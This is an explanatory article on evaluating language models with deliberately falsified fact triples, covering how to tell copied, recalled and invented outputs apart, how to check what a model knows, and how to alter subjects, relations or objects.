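# Counterfactual fact triples as a test of whether language models copy, recall or invent facts

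## Why true facts cannot show whether a model reads its input

A counterfactual fact triple is a short statement about real things, made false on purpose, such as that Marie Curie's place of birth is Lisbon. Researchers give such statements to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask for a sentence that expresses them. A model that writes "Lisbon" has taken the city from its input, while one that writes "Warsaw" has used what it learned in training. If the statement were true, both models would write "Warsaw", and the output would not show which of them had used the input.

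### Triples, graphs and text

A triple states one fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). The Resource Description Framework (RDF) is a web standard for this format, and W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) starts with simple examples such as Bob being a friend of Alice. Many writers call the relation a predicate or a property. The relation runs from subject to object, so (Marie Curie, child, Irène Joliot-Curie) is true but would be false with the two names swapped. The object can be another thing, such as a city, or a value, such as a date.

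W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* defines a graph as a set of triples. Warsaw is the object of the Curie triple and the subject of (Warsaw, country, Poland), and many millions of such links make a knowledge graph. Two knowledge graphs, Wikidata and DBpedia, supply much of the material for the tests. Volunteers edit Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation hosts and which held more than 123 million entries of all kinds in October 2026. DBpedia uses software to extract its triples from Wikipedia articles. Carnegie Hall Data Lab's *Marie Curie*, a database record that lists her as a speaker, matches her to Wikidata item Q7186 and the DBpedia entry "Marie_Curie". Her birthplace is a safe fact to use because the American Institute of Physics biography *From Poland to Paris* puts her birth in Warsaw on 7 November 1867.

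Data-to-text generation is the task of writing natural sentences that state all of the given data and nothing else. Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*, give an example with two triples about one man, his birth date (1964-10-13) and his occupation (fighter pilot). A good output is "Nie Haisheng is a fighter pilot born on October 13th 1964". An output fails if it drops the occupation or adds that Nie has flown in space, which is true but not in the data. The standard collections for the task follow the same rule. One of them, WebNLG, contains graphs of one to seven triples that people have put into words. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) chose it for *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* partly because its texts express every triple and add almost nothing.

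For a long time, programs produced such sentences by filling prewritten templates, so the facts in them came from the input. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (Axelsson and Skantze, 2023) traces this method back to stock market reports of the 1980s and weather forecasts of the 1990s. A template contains no stored facts about Marie Curie, so if the input for a slot is Lisbon, Lisbon appears in the sentence.

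A language model can draw facts from its training as well as from its input. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) call what a model has learned in training parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights. They call what a text supplies at the moment of use contextual knowledge. If someone asks a model for Curie's birthplace and provides no data, the answer "Warsaw" can only come from parametric knowledge, or "memory" for short. When the input contradicts memory, researchers call this a context-memory conflict.

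An output is faithful if it agrees with the input, whether or not the input is true, and factual if it agrees with the world. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses these definitions. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) give an example in which the input puts the founding of Google in 2001 and the model writes 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. They complain that people who sort errors by faithfulness and factuality end up counting any true output as faithful. This is a fair criticism of careless use, but the definition of faithfulness still works if people check the output only against the input.

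### Two sources, one answer

Suppose the tested model receives the triple (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) and names Warsaw in its sentence. The output is both faithful to the triple and true. It would look the same whether the model copied the object from the triple or read only as far as "place of birth" and recalled the city from memory.

More true triples do not help. Let *c* be the chance that the model copies the object from its input, and *r* the chance that it takes the object from memory instead. On a true triple whose object the model has also stored, both routes end in the same word:

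P(Warsaw) = *c* + *r*

A model that gets 98 in 100 true triples right might have *c* = 0.98 and *r* = 0, the reverse, or anything in between. Testing it on a thousand more true triples would only give a more precise estimate of *c* + *r*. True triples can expose some errors, such as writing "Porto" for Warsaw, but they cannot show whether the model copied or recalled the answers it got right.

Deleting the object from a true fact and asking the model to fill the gap measures what the model can recall. It does not show whether the model still recalls the object, rather than copying it, when the input already contains the answer.

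So the tester changes the object. Given (Marie Curie, place of birth, Lisbon), the sum splits into its parts:

- The output "Lisbon" is copied, and its frequency estimates *c*.
- The output "Warsaw" is recalled, and its frequency estimates *r*.
- The output "Porto" is invented: the value is neither in the input nor in memory. It makes up the remainder, 1 − *c* − *r*.

All three labels are necessary. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024), which studies models that look up documents before they answer, uses only two. It counts a model as relying on memory if the model keeps giving the correct answer when the context is false, and as copying if it does anything else. Under this rule, "Porto" would be counted as copying because it is not the stored answer, even though it does not appear in the model's input.

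The algebra assumes that *c* and *r* stay the same when Lisbon replaces Warsaw, but they may change. A model might copy as long as the data look normal and rely on memory only when something looks wrong, or it might attend more closely to a strange value than to a familiar one. Strictly, the altered triple measures what the model does when its input conflicts with its memory. It is reasonable to infer from this how the model treats true data, but the test alone does not justify that inference.

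The argument also depends on what the model has stored, and a triple's truth matters only because it affects whether the triple matches that. If a model has wrongly stored Kraków as Curie's birthplace, even the true triple contradicts its memory. If it has stored nothing about her birthplace, the false triple contradicts nothing, so an output of "Lisbon" is weak evidence that the model would follow its input over a conflicting memory.

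A model may also have memorized the human-written sentences in public test data, along with the facts. The whole of WebNLG had been online for more than three years by the time Mille and colleagues set their task. A model trained on it in that time could produce a polished answer to a true item with very little reading of the input.

### From questions to triples

The method comes from question answering. Longpre and colleagues, at Apple and the University of California, Irvine, start from a question *q*, its answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains the answer. They replace every mention of *a* in the passage with another name, *a′*, which becomes the new right answer:

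(*q*, *a*, *c*) → (*q*, *a′*, *c′*)

In their example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and in the altered passage the country declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model that still answers "Germany" has recalled the fact. They sort answers into "original" (recalled), "substitute" (copied) and "other". "Other" is broader than invented because it also includes names the model picked from the wrong place in the passage.

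Researchers had already swapped names in texts, for instance to test whether programs that detect names, or that work out which words refer to the same person, could handle unfamiliar names. Longpre and colleagues instead swapped names to make a text contradict a model's memory.

False facts in passages give results that are hard to interpret, though. The sentences around "Lisbon" may still mention Poland, and a wrong answer may only mean that the model failed to find the right one in the text. A single triple has no surrounding text, so it avoids both problems. Axelsson and Skantze applied the idea to triples in 2023, and the GEM shared task adopted their design in 2024. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues then applied it to local facts from the Czech Republic and Slovakia in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026).

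### Three versions of one input

All of these studies write each input in three parallel versions. The factual version is the source fact as it stands. The counterfactual version puts other real things of the same kind in its place, a city for a city or a date for a date. The fictional version uses invented names. Applied to Curie's birthplace, with only the object changed in the counterfactual version, the scheme looks like this:

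| Version | Triple | What the model has stored | If the output repeats the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) | Warsaw | Copied or recalled |
| Counterfactual | (Marie Curie, place of birth, Lisbon) | Warsaw | Copied |
| Fictional | (Ilvane Dorrick, place of birth, Quelmoor) | Nothing | Copied |

The obvious comparison is factual against counterfactual, and it mixes two effects. Moving from Warsaw to Lisbon takes away the help that memory gave, and it also brings in a rival answer. A drop in faithfulness could come from either. The fictional version is there to separate them. Nobody has stored facts about Ilvane Dorrick, so memory can neither help nor compete, and whatever errors remain are ordinary slips in handling data. Writing F, C and N for the share of faithful outputs on factual, counterfactual and fictional ("novel") inputs:

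F − C = (F − N) + (N − C)

F − N is the value of memory's help, and N − C is the pull of the rival answer.

The split is imperfect because invented names are also harder to handle. The model may never have produced the string "Quelmoor", while Warsaw and Lisbon are both familiar. Any trouble with strange names lowers N, which inflates the apparent help from memory and shrinks the apparent pull of the rival by the same amount, while F − C stays the same. A small gap between fictional and counterfactual inputs is therefore poor evidence that stored answers exert no pull.

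The comparison works only if the versions are parallel. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, CofCa, for comparing factual and fictional material built from different passages and questions. A gap in scores between the two could mean that memory matters, or only that one set was harder. *MemoReason* keeps the document and the question and replaces the names, dates and numbers inside them. It then takes the difference in scores within each pair, so that a hard question is hard in both versions. Axelsson and Skantze do the same with triples, keeping the graph's shape and relations but changing the names. They replace subjects as well as objects, which changes whose stored facts the model could draw on.

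Copying can also be tested without a true version of the fact. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which describes a technique for loading a document into a model's add-on weights before the questions arrive, includes pairs of passages that differ only in one invented value and asks the same question about both. If the answer changes with the passage, it came from the passage, since memory would have given the same answer twice. These pairs directly show that the model is reading, but because it has no stored answer to an invented fact, they cannot show which source it follows when passage and memory conflict. To test that, the paper uses separate items that contradict something the model answers correctly unaided, and it counts each answer as context (from the passage) or prior (from memory).

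### Why the false input sets the standard

If the input gives a false birthplace for Marie Curie and the model writes the real one, the answer counts as an error even though it is true, because the task is to put the given data into words. Kochelka and colleagues instruct the model to use only the input triples and preserve every value exactly. In a second run, they also tell it to treat all triples as authoritative and to add no corrections, hedges, refusals or disclaimers. Human raters need the reminder too. Axelsson and Skantze had theirs confirm that they were to judge whether the text matched the input, not whether it was accurate, and discarded the ratings of three who indicated that they had not understood this.

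Whether a model follows a false triple matters mainly because the model may be unable to tell it from a new fact. Longpre and colleagues worry most about facts that change after training ends. If a company appointed a new director last week, the database is right and the model's memory is out of date, and the two conflict just as a triple that gives Lisbon conflicts with a memory of Warsaw. A model that replaces Lisbon with Warsaw without saying so may also replace the new director with the old one. Testers use an obvious falsehood so that they know in advance which answer comes from the input and which from memory.

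Still, people sometimes want a correction, for example when they have typed the wrong city into a form. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a paper on a tool for checking facts in generated text, repeats a point from earlier research that content that goes beyond the input can be useful if it is true. Longpre and colleagues also grant that a model may have good reason to doubt a nonsensical passage, such as one of their altered passages in which the United Nations replaces Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven.

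But a correction helps only if the user can see it. A model could write the sentence with Lisbon in it and add that the record looks wrong, which leaves the decision to the user. Silently substituting Warsaw hides both the bad record and the fact that the model overrode it. "Warsaw" is a recalled value whether or not the correction is welcome, so someone who would prefer a model that corrects its data can run the same test with the same three labels and prefer a different result.

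## Choosing facts that the tested model already knows

A false triple conflicts with a model's memory only if the model has stored a different answer, and small models often have stored none. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found that GPT-2 almost never used memory for book authors because it could not name them in the first place. The tester therefore has to check which facts the model has stored before altering any.

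### Asking without the triple

The obvious way to find out what a model knows is to ask it without supplying the triple, for example where Marie Curie was born. Researchers call this closed-book questioning. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models questions made from Wikidata triples. ChatGPT got 44.6% right and 44.4% wrong, and answered "unknown" to the rest. The researchers discarded the unknowns but kept the wrong answers, since a wrong answer is also stored in the weights. For example, ChatGPT said that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*. The producer was Otto Preminger, so the passage that contradicted ChatGPT's memory was true.

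One reply is weak evidence that a model has a stable answer. Xie and colleagues showed each model the account it had given from memory, as evidence, and asked the question again. Depending on the model, between 2.3% and 16.6% of the answers changed, and the researchers dropped those questions. It also matters whether the model may decline to answer. *MemToC* (2026), a test of conflicts between memory and the output of software tools, requires a best guess every time, so some of its "memory" answers may not reflect anything the model knows.

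Models choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from a set of probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) draw 100 answers over 20 wordings of a question and use statistical tests to sort the result into five groups: consistently right, consistently wrong, split between answers that include the right one, split between wrong answers, and no knowledge. They object to summarising the spread with a single uncertainty score. Answers split 45/45/10 and answers split 60/20/20 both have an entropy of about 1.37 bits, although two answers tie for first place in the first case and one clearly leads in the second. This matters for scoring because if a model's answers are split between Warsaw and Kraków, its "Kraków" would count as invented although it came from memory.

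A hundred samples per fact is expensive. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) grades facts from "HighlyKnown" to "Unknown" by combining sampled answers with greedy ones, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use eight samples per question and a stricter rule. If *g*(*q*) is the share of correct answers to question *q*, leaving out the few that a grader cannot call right or wrong, a model knows a fact only if

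*g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every question *q* about the fact.

Two of the four questions ask for the object and two ask for the subject. The subject questions are too strict for a test that alters only objects, because a model that cannot name Curie when asked about Warsaw may still replace "Lisbon" with "Warsaw". GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked for the object, but 74% when asked for the subject. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that followed the source text closely and more natural ones.

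Closed-book questions miss facts that a model has stored but does not produce. When Calderon and colleagues gave the strongest models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact, the models could supply the missing object for 95–98% of facts. The same models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when asked directly, or 11–12% when they could reason before answering. A tester who checks knowledge with reasoning off but runs the test with it on will therefore misclassify many facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also warns that a wrong greedy answer does not show that the fact is absent, because the model may still occasionally produce the right answer when sampled.

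A hint can help a model recall a fact that it cannot produce when asked directly. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives the model only the first token of the answer and has it complete the rest, with wrong first tokens as a control. The other triples in an input may also act as hints. For example, a model that cannot name a scientist's birthplace when asked might name it once the input mentions her country and university.

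### Comparing probabilities, and asking for a label

If the weights are open, the tester can compare the probabilities of true and false objects directly. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

*K* = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

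If Warsaw scores higher than Paris, Lisbon and Porto but lower than Kraków, *K* is 0.75. The result depends on which wrong answers the tester includes and how the answers are scored. Gekhman and colleagues also scored answers with a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, and found on average 40% more knowledge than the output probabilities showed. For 9% of questions, this classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

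This kind of stored knowledge is unsuitable for the test, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts is unlikely to displace Lisbon. Multiple-choice questions can also detect knowledge that a model may not produce, since recognising an answer is easier than producing it. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training cut a model's score on open trivia questions from 63.1 to 43.8 but hardly changed its multiple-choice accuracy.

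A model can also give the correct answer a high probability without having stored the fact. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name looks Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 facts from a widely used collection, CounterFact, that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that 510 probably rested on shortcuts of this kind, and that 365 were too obscure for the model to have memorized. To find such shortcuts, they put invented names into the same sentences. If the model still answers confidently, it cannot be recalling a fact about the person. After they filtered their own set for confidence, shortcuts and fame, 191 facts were left for GPT-2 XL.

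Items that the model answers by guessing from a name still have some use, because the guess conflicts with the input. But they measure how strongly a stereotype influences the model, and the same stereotype affects the fictional version. If an invented person has a Swedish-sounding name, the model can still guess an answer from the name, even though it has stored no facts about that person.

Testers can also ask the model to label each triple as factual, counterfactual or fictional. Kochelka and colleagues did this five times per input and got accuracies of 33–54%, compared with 33% for guessing. One small model gave the same label all five times on 93% of inputs and was right on 36%. Even a correct label is weak evidence of what value the model has stored, because a model can reject a triple that puts a medieval king's death in 1987 even if it can't recall when he died. Labels help show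 which inputs a model tends to label as untrue, but repeated closed-book answers are better evidence of what it would write from memory.

### The Fakepedia filter

The best-documented filter of this kind belongs to Fakepedia, a set of false encyclopedia paragraphs that Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*. They started from ParaRel, a collection of 27,610 Wikipedia triples with handwritten sentence templates, and proceeded as follows:

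1. They kept the templates that end with the object and cut the object off, leaving prompts such as "The headquarter of [X] is in".
2. They ran GPT2-XL on the prompts and kept a triple only if the true object was the model's most probable next token. This left 5,327 triples, about 19%.
3. For each of these they collected other objects from the same Wikidata category and took the four that GPT2-XL considered least likely.

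Monea and colleagues replaced the object of each of 5,327 facts with four alternatives, producing 21,308 counterfactual triples. In one of them, Nintendo develops Apple's operating system iOS 8. The researchers chose unlikely objects so that the model could not produce them from partly remembered facts and would have to take them from the text.

The filter makes a conflict likely, at least for GPT2-XL. But it accepts a top-ranked answer however the model reached it, so Saynova and colleagues' objection applies. A product whose name contains its maker's name, for example, would pass easily even if the model only guessed the maker. The 21,308 items are also not independent, because each fact the model only guessed produces four bad items.

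Monea and colleagues then checked whether other models knew the same facts. Given the true and the false object with no paragraph, nine models picked the true one in 94.4% to 100% of cases. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because guessing gives 50% and the filter had chosen false objects that were implausible. Their separate check on Llama 2 7B is more convincing, since the true object was the model's most probable next token for 95% of the facts. GPT2-XL is a small model, so larger models probably also know the facts it knows. Small models would be less likely to know facts chosen with a large one.

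### What filtering does to comparisons

Filtering separately for each model gives every model a different test. *Task Matters* (2025) ended up with 2,893 usable items for Mistral-7B, 456 for OLMo2-13B and 177 for OLMo2-7B. A difference in these models' scores could come from the models or from the items. Stronger models can also have smaller test sets. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) examines cases in which the model is wrong and the document is right, and larger models left fewer of these cases to study because they made fewer mistakes.

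Using one model to filter the facts for every model is no better. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) removed the items that a chosen model found easy and showed that the ranking of the other models could depend on which model did the filtering. Fakepedia does the opposite and keeps facts that GPT2-XL remembers strongly, but it has a similar problem, because only GPT2-XL is tested on a set based entirely on its own memory. Such a set also becomes outdated as new models are released. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reuses ConflictQA, whose "memory answers" are those GPT-4 gave when the set was made. Because newer models may answer differently, the paper draws five new closed-book answers from each model before testing.

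The runs used to select the facts should not also supply the baseline. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long documents, removes questions that at least two of three models can answer without the documents, and points out that this makes those models' closed-book scores on the remaining questions too low by construction. A conflict test has the opposite bias because it keeps the facts that the model answers correctly. Some of those answers are lucky, so the baseline will overstate how well the model knows the selected facts.

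Doing without a filter is worse, though. Let *k* be the share of source facts the model knows, and *r* the share of those on which it writes the stored value over the input. Ignoring lucky guesses, recalled answers make up

*R* = *k* × *r*

of all outputs. A model that knows 90% of the facts and overrides the input on 10% of them has *R* = 9%. So does a model that knows 30% and overrides the input on 30% of them, although its memory is three times as likely to win a real conflict.

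One solution is to use only facts that all the tested models know. Every model then faces the same items and has something to recall for each. But the weakest model limits the set, adding a model can change every model's scores, and the remaining facts are mostly famous. The alternative is to run all the items and report known and unknown facts separately for each model. *MemToC* does something similar, sorting items into four groups by whether the model's own answer and the supplied value are right or wrong. This approach uses every item, and the unknown facts show how well the model copies when it has no competing answer in memory. However, the set of known facts still differs between models.

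Separate reporting is the better default because it shows both *k* and *r*. The shared facts can then be used to check the ranking. If two models swap places on the shared set, the first ranking probably came from the choice of facts.

### Famous facts and outdated facts

Fame is an easy proxy for what a model knows, and testers usually measure it by Wikipedia page views. It is a better proxy for recall than for storage. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% and 63.3% of those stored facts, respectively. Fame may also affect how strongly a model favors its memory over conflicting text. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage that agreed with its memory and one that did not, its answers matched its memory about 80% of the time on the most popular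 subjects. A test set made up only of celebrities and capitals will therefore probably show more conflict between memory and text than a company would see with its own customer records.

If a fact has changed since a model was trained, a tester can mistake recall for copying. Fouilhé and colleagues use the example of the men's football world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. Suppose a tester changes the source fact from Spain to Argentina. This "counterfactual" triple matches the memory of a model trained before the final, so an output of "Argentina" counts as copied even though the model may have recalled it. Calderon and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting only facts that cannot change, which favours birthplaces over job titles. Testers can also catch such cases by comparing the altered value with the model's closed-book answer.

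### New data or local knowledge

A model may have memorized the false triples in a public test set as well as the reference sentences. To deal with the memorized triples, a tester can keep the source facts, which the model is supposed to know anyway, and draw new false alternatives for every run.

For ordinary data-to-text generation, Kasner and Dušek (2024) collected new inputs in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*. Their tool, Quintd, downloads records from five public sources. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they used it to gather 1,000 inputs: weather forecasts, ice hockey results, phone specifications, health statistics and Wikidata entries. The inputs have no human-written reference texts that a model could have memorized. Human annotators found errors in 76–86% of the outputs of three small open models of the time. On the Wikidata entries, the errors were mostly additions that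 the data did not support, and the models seldom contradicted the data.

Recently downloaded data can contain old facts. The weather and the hockey results were new, but one of the phones came out in 2014, and the life-expectancy series go back to 1950. Data that was new in 2023 may be in the training data of current models, so a tester would have to run Quintd again. *Where's Waldo?* (2026), which studies conflicts between documents in different languages, keeps a question only if the item is later than the model's reported training cutoff and the model fails to answer it unaided. This leaves 23.8% of the questions on average.

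Facts that are well known in only one region are a compromise between new facts and famous ones. For *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers in the Czech Republic to browse Wikipedia for facts about Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine that are common knowledge there but largely unknown abroad. As a rough guide, at least 10,000 people should know each fact. The researchers checked every question and threw out 22%. The best open model they tried answered just over 40% of the text questions correctly. Kochelka and colleagues took their source facts from this collection to reduce the risk that models had seen the data. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) offer a larger collection, *MultiLoKo*, with 500 locally sourced questions in each of 31 languages. They also found that the language of the question substantially affects the score, so testers should check a model's knowledge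 in the language of the test.

These local facts came from Wikipedia, so they do appear in training data, but they are rare there and a model may not recall many of them. If a model can recall 40% of the source facts, at most 40% of the altered triples can contradict a correct memory, and an average over the whole set will understate the effect of the conflict. With new data, there is no conflict at all. A model cannot have memorized yesterday's hockey score, so a triple with a changed score is equivalent to a fictional triple with real names. Quintd is therefore a good source for the control group, but the conflicts have to come from older facts that the model can be shown to recall.

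## Altering the subject, the relation or the object

A tester can make a triple false by changing its subject, relation or object, and each change makes it contradict a different stored fact. The tester therefore has to choose which part to change before checking what the model knows. For example, if the tester replaces Marie Curie with Albert Einstein in a triple about her birthplace, the tester needs to check whether the model knows where Einstein was born, not where Curie was.

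All three changes start from a source fact (*s*, *r*, *o*) and take replacements from a knowledge graph. O(*s*, *r*) is the set of true objects of subject *s* under relation *r*. For example, O(Marie Curie, place of birth) contains only Warsaw, while O(Marie Curie, child) contains her daughters Irène and Ève.

### Changing the object

To alter the object, the tester needs a value *o′* that is of the right kind and lies outside O(*s*, *r*):

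1. Collect the objects that other subjects have under the same relation. For "place of birth", these are the places where other people were born.
2. Keep those in the same class as the true object, so that a city replaces a city.
3. Remove every true object of the source fact, along with its other names and any place that contains it or lies inside it.
4. Remove the tested model's closed-book answer, in case it differs from the true object.
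5. Draw *o′* from what is left.

If the draw gives Lisbon, the result is (Marie Curie, place of birth, Lisbon), and the stored fact at stake is Curie's birthplace.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) built *FactKG*, a set of 108,000 claims for testing whether programs can check statements against DBpedia, and made many of the claims false by replacing parts of them. They warn that a random replacement can turn "The White House is in Washington, D.C." into "The White House is in America", which is still true. The Curie triple would also still be true if the replacement were "Poland".

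The relation also affects how sure the tester can be that the new triple is false. A person has only one birthplace, so if the graph gives Warsaw as Curie's, every other city is wrong. But people can have several occupations, awards and homes, and no knowledge graph lists them all. Curie may have lived in a town that the graph doesn't list among her homes. Triples whose relation allows only one object are therefore the safest to alter.

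### Changing the subject

To alter the subject, the tester picks another subject *s′* that has an object under the same relation, and checks that *o* is not in O(*s′*, *r*). Replacing Curie with Einstein gives (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Warsaw), so the test now depends on facts the model has learned about Einstein rather than Curie. Einstein was born in Ulm, which makes "Warsaw" the copied answer and "Ulm" the recalled one.

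The tester could have produced the same triple by starting from (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm) and changing the object. For a single triple, then, changing the subject gives nothing new. It also adds work, because a tester who has already filtered the source facts for those the model has stored must filter again for the new subjects. Axelsson and Skantze replaced people with other people drawn at random from Wikidata. Most people in Wikidata are obscure, so many of the false triples may have contradicted nothing that ChatGPT had stored.

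For some relations, a model can also correct the triple by changing its subject. Given (Italy, capital, Paris), a model could replace the object and write that Rome is the capital of Italy, or replace the subject and write that Paris is the capital of France. In both cases it recalls a fact. A change of subject is less likely with the Einstein triple because many people were born in Warsaw, so the city alone is unlikely to make a model recall Curie.

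### Changing the relation

The tester can also keep both ends of the triple and replace what connects them. "Place of death" in place of "place of birth" gives (Marie Curie, place of death, Warsaw). This is false, since Curie died in a sanatorium at Passy in the French Alps. The new relation *r′* has to meet three conditions:

- It accepts a subject and an object of these kinds.
- The new triple is false, so *o* is not in O(*s*, *r′*).
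- The model knows a true object for *s* under *r′*, or there is no stored answer to compete with the input.

Few relations can link Curie to Warsaw in a triple that is false but still makes sense. "Residence" fails because she grew up in Warsaw, which makes the triple true. "Work location" is arguable because she had some laboratory training there before she left for Paris. "Spouse" and "date of birth" produce nonsense because Warsaw is neither a person nor a date. "Place of burial" would work. Someone changing the object can choose from thousands of cities, but this source fact offers perhaps two usable relations, and somebody has to find them by hand.

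The outputs are also harder to interpret, because a model can recall either of two facts. Given "Marie Curie died in Warsaw", it can correct the object ("Marie Curie died in Passy") or the relation ("Marie Curie was born in Warsaw"). A program that searches only for "Warsaw" would count the second correction as copied, so the tester has to check the verb too. The closed-book questions also have to cover both Curie's birthplace and her place of death.

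Swapping the subject and the object amounts to changing the relation. For example, the false triple (Irène Joliot-Curie, child, Marie Curie) means the same as (Marie Curie, parent, Irène Joliot-Curie). A swap produces a meaningful false triple only if the subject and object are the same kind of thing and the relation doesn't hold in both directions. Swapping a "place of birth" triple can give the meaningless (Warsaw, place of birth, Marie Curie), and a swapped "spouse" triple is still true.

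Labels such as "child" do not make clear which person is the child. Someone could read the swapped triple "Irène Joliot-Curie / Child / Marie Curie" to mean that Irène is Marie's child, which is correct. In pilot tests, Axelsson and Skantze found that both ChatGPT and human raters often confused the direction of "child", "mother", "father" and "godparent", and they changed the labels to "has child", "has mother" and so on. Without this change, a tester cannot know whether a model corrected a swapped triple or misread the label.

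| Change | Triple given to the model | Copied | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | (Marie Curie, place of birth, Lisbon) | Curie was born in Lisbon | Curie was born in Warsaw |
| Subject | (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Warsaw) | Einstein was born in Warsaw | Einstein was born in Ulm |
| Relation | (Marie Curie, place of death, Warsaw) | Curie died in Warsaw | Curie died in Passy, or Curie was born in Warsaw |
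| Direction | (Irène Joliot-Curie, has child, Marie Curie) | Irène was Marie's mother | Irène was Marie's daughter, or Irène's children were Hélène and Pierre |

Most published sets avoid these difficulties by changing only subjects or objects, as Axelsson and Skantze, Mille and colleagues, and Monea and colleagues do. In *FactKG*, however, Kim and colleagues swap relations that take the same kinds of subject and object, such as a player's current team and former team, and they choose from just four groups of compatible relations. For another type of claim, they had to select 22 relations by hand, because the rest could produce sentences like "Meyer Werft had a location".

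Two graduate students agreed that 99.4% of a sample of 1,000 altered claims from *FactKG* were false. The sample mixed changed relations with changed entities, so it does not show how reliable the relation changes are on their own. In the team example, the altered claim might still be true, since a player can return to a former club. *FactKG* also makes its changes in sentences that a program must then label as supported or refuted, so it does not test whether a model would put an altered relation into words.

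*ClimateViz* (2025), a set of claims about scientific charts, makes a similar change by replacing the quantity a claim is about, for example "mean maximum temperature" with "mean minimum temperature". Two experts check each accepted false claim against the chart. This is easier than verifying a false claim with a knowledge graph, because the chart shows which version is true. But a model is unlikely to have memorized the values in a particular chart, so these claims mostly test reading. Testing relation changes against memory would still require a new set, built from well-known facts and a handwritten list of relation pairs.

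### How close the replacement should be

"The same kind" can mean several things. *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (2024) gives formal definitions for a related task, in which a program reads a sentence and names the relation between two things in it. If *D* is a collection of sentences labelled with their triples, the possible replacements for an object *o* under relation *r* fall into three sets:

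- **Same role:** values that appear in *D* as the object of *r* in some other sentence.
- **Same type:** values of the same type as *o* that appear as the object of a different relation.
- **Different type:** values of another type, which never appear as the object of *r*.

For birthplaces, the same-role and same-type sets are nearly identical, because almost every city is somebody's birthplace. They differ for capitals. If Paris is replaced, Tokyo is a same-role value because it is the capital of Japan, while Lyon is a same-type value because it is a city but not a national capital. A date would be a different-type value. The paper applies the same definitions to subjects, and to changing the subject and object together.

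Longpre and colleagues sort answers into only five types: people, dates, numbers, organisations and places. Their standard method draws a replacement of the same type from the other answers in the dataset, so a river could replace a city. Wikidata's finer classes prevent this. Longpre and colleagues also define three variants. One deliberately swaps in an answer of the wrong type. Another draws from Wikidata entities within a chosen range of popularity, which lets the tester hold the replacement's popularity constant. The last replaces the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Warszawa" for "Warsaw". That triple remains true, so it is a useful control. If the model still writes "Warsaw", it is changing the wording even though the facts don't conflict.

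A replacement of the same type can still be close to the original or far from it. Kraków is close to Warsaw because it is also a large Polish city, Lisbon is further away, and a village in Peru is further still. Researchers have measured this distance in different ways. Monea and colleagues chose the objects to which GPT2-XL assigned the lowest probability. Kim and colleagues chose entities more than four links away, in the DBpedia graph, from every entity in the claim. Many entities lie within four links of a famous person, so this rule probably favours obscure replacements.

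If the altered object is a near value such as "Kraków", a model that recalls only that Curie came from some Polish city could produce it without using the triple, and the tester would count the answer as copied. A distant value makes this unlikely, but the model may correct it as an obvious mistake even though it would have accepted a subtler one. Distant values are better for showing that a model can use its input, although near values are closer to the errors in real databases.

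There is little evidence on how much the distance between the original and its replacement matters. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) compared random replacements with plausible ones, taken from other valid answers to the same question. On a set of ambiguous questions, the choice made little difference. On a set whose answers depend on the time or place of asking, the model adopted the plausible replacements more often. But in a related analysis, every score on that second set is 0%, 33.33% or 66.67%, as it would be with three questions, so the set seems to have been tiny. Using near and distant replacements for the same source facts, and reporting the results separately, would give better evidence.

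### Two altered copies of one fact

A model tested on one altered triple can give the "copied" answer by luck. This is very unlikely for birthplaces, but more likely for relations with few possible objects. A model that ignored the altered object and picked one of the seven continents at random would match it one time in seven.

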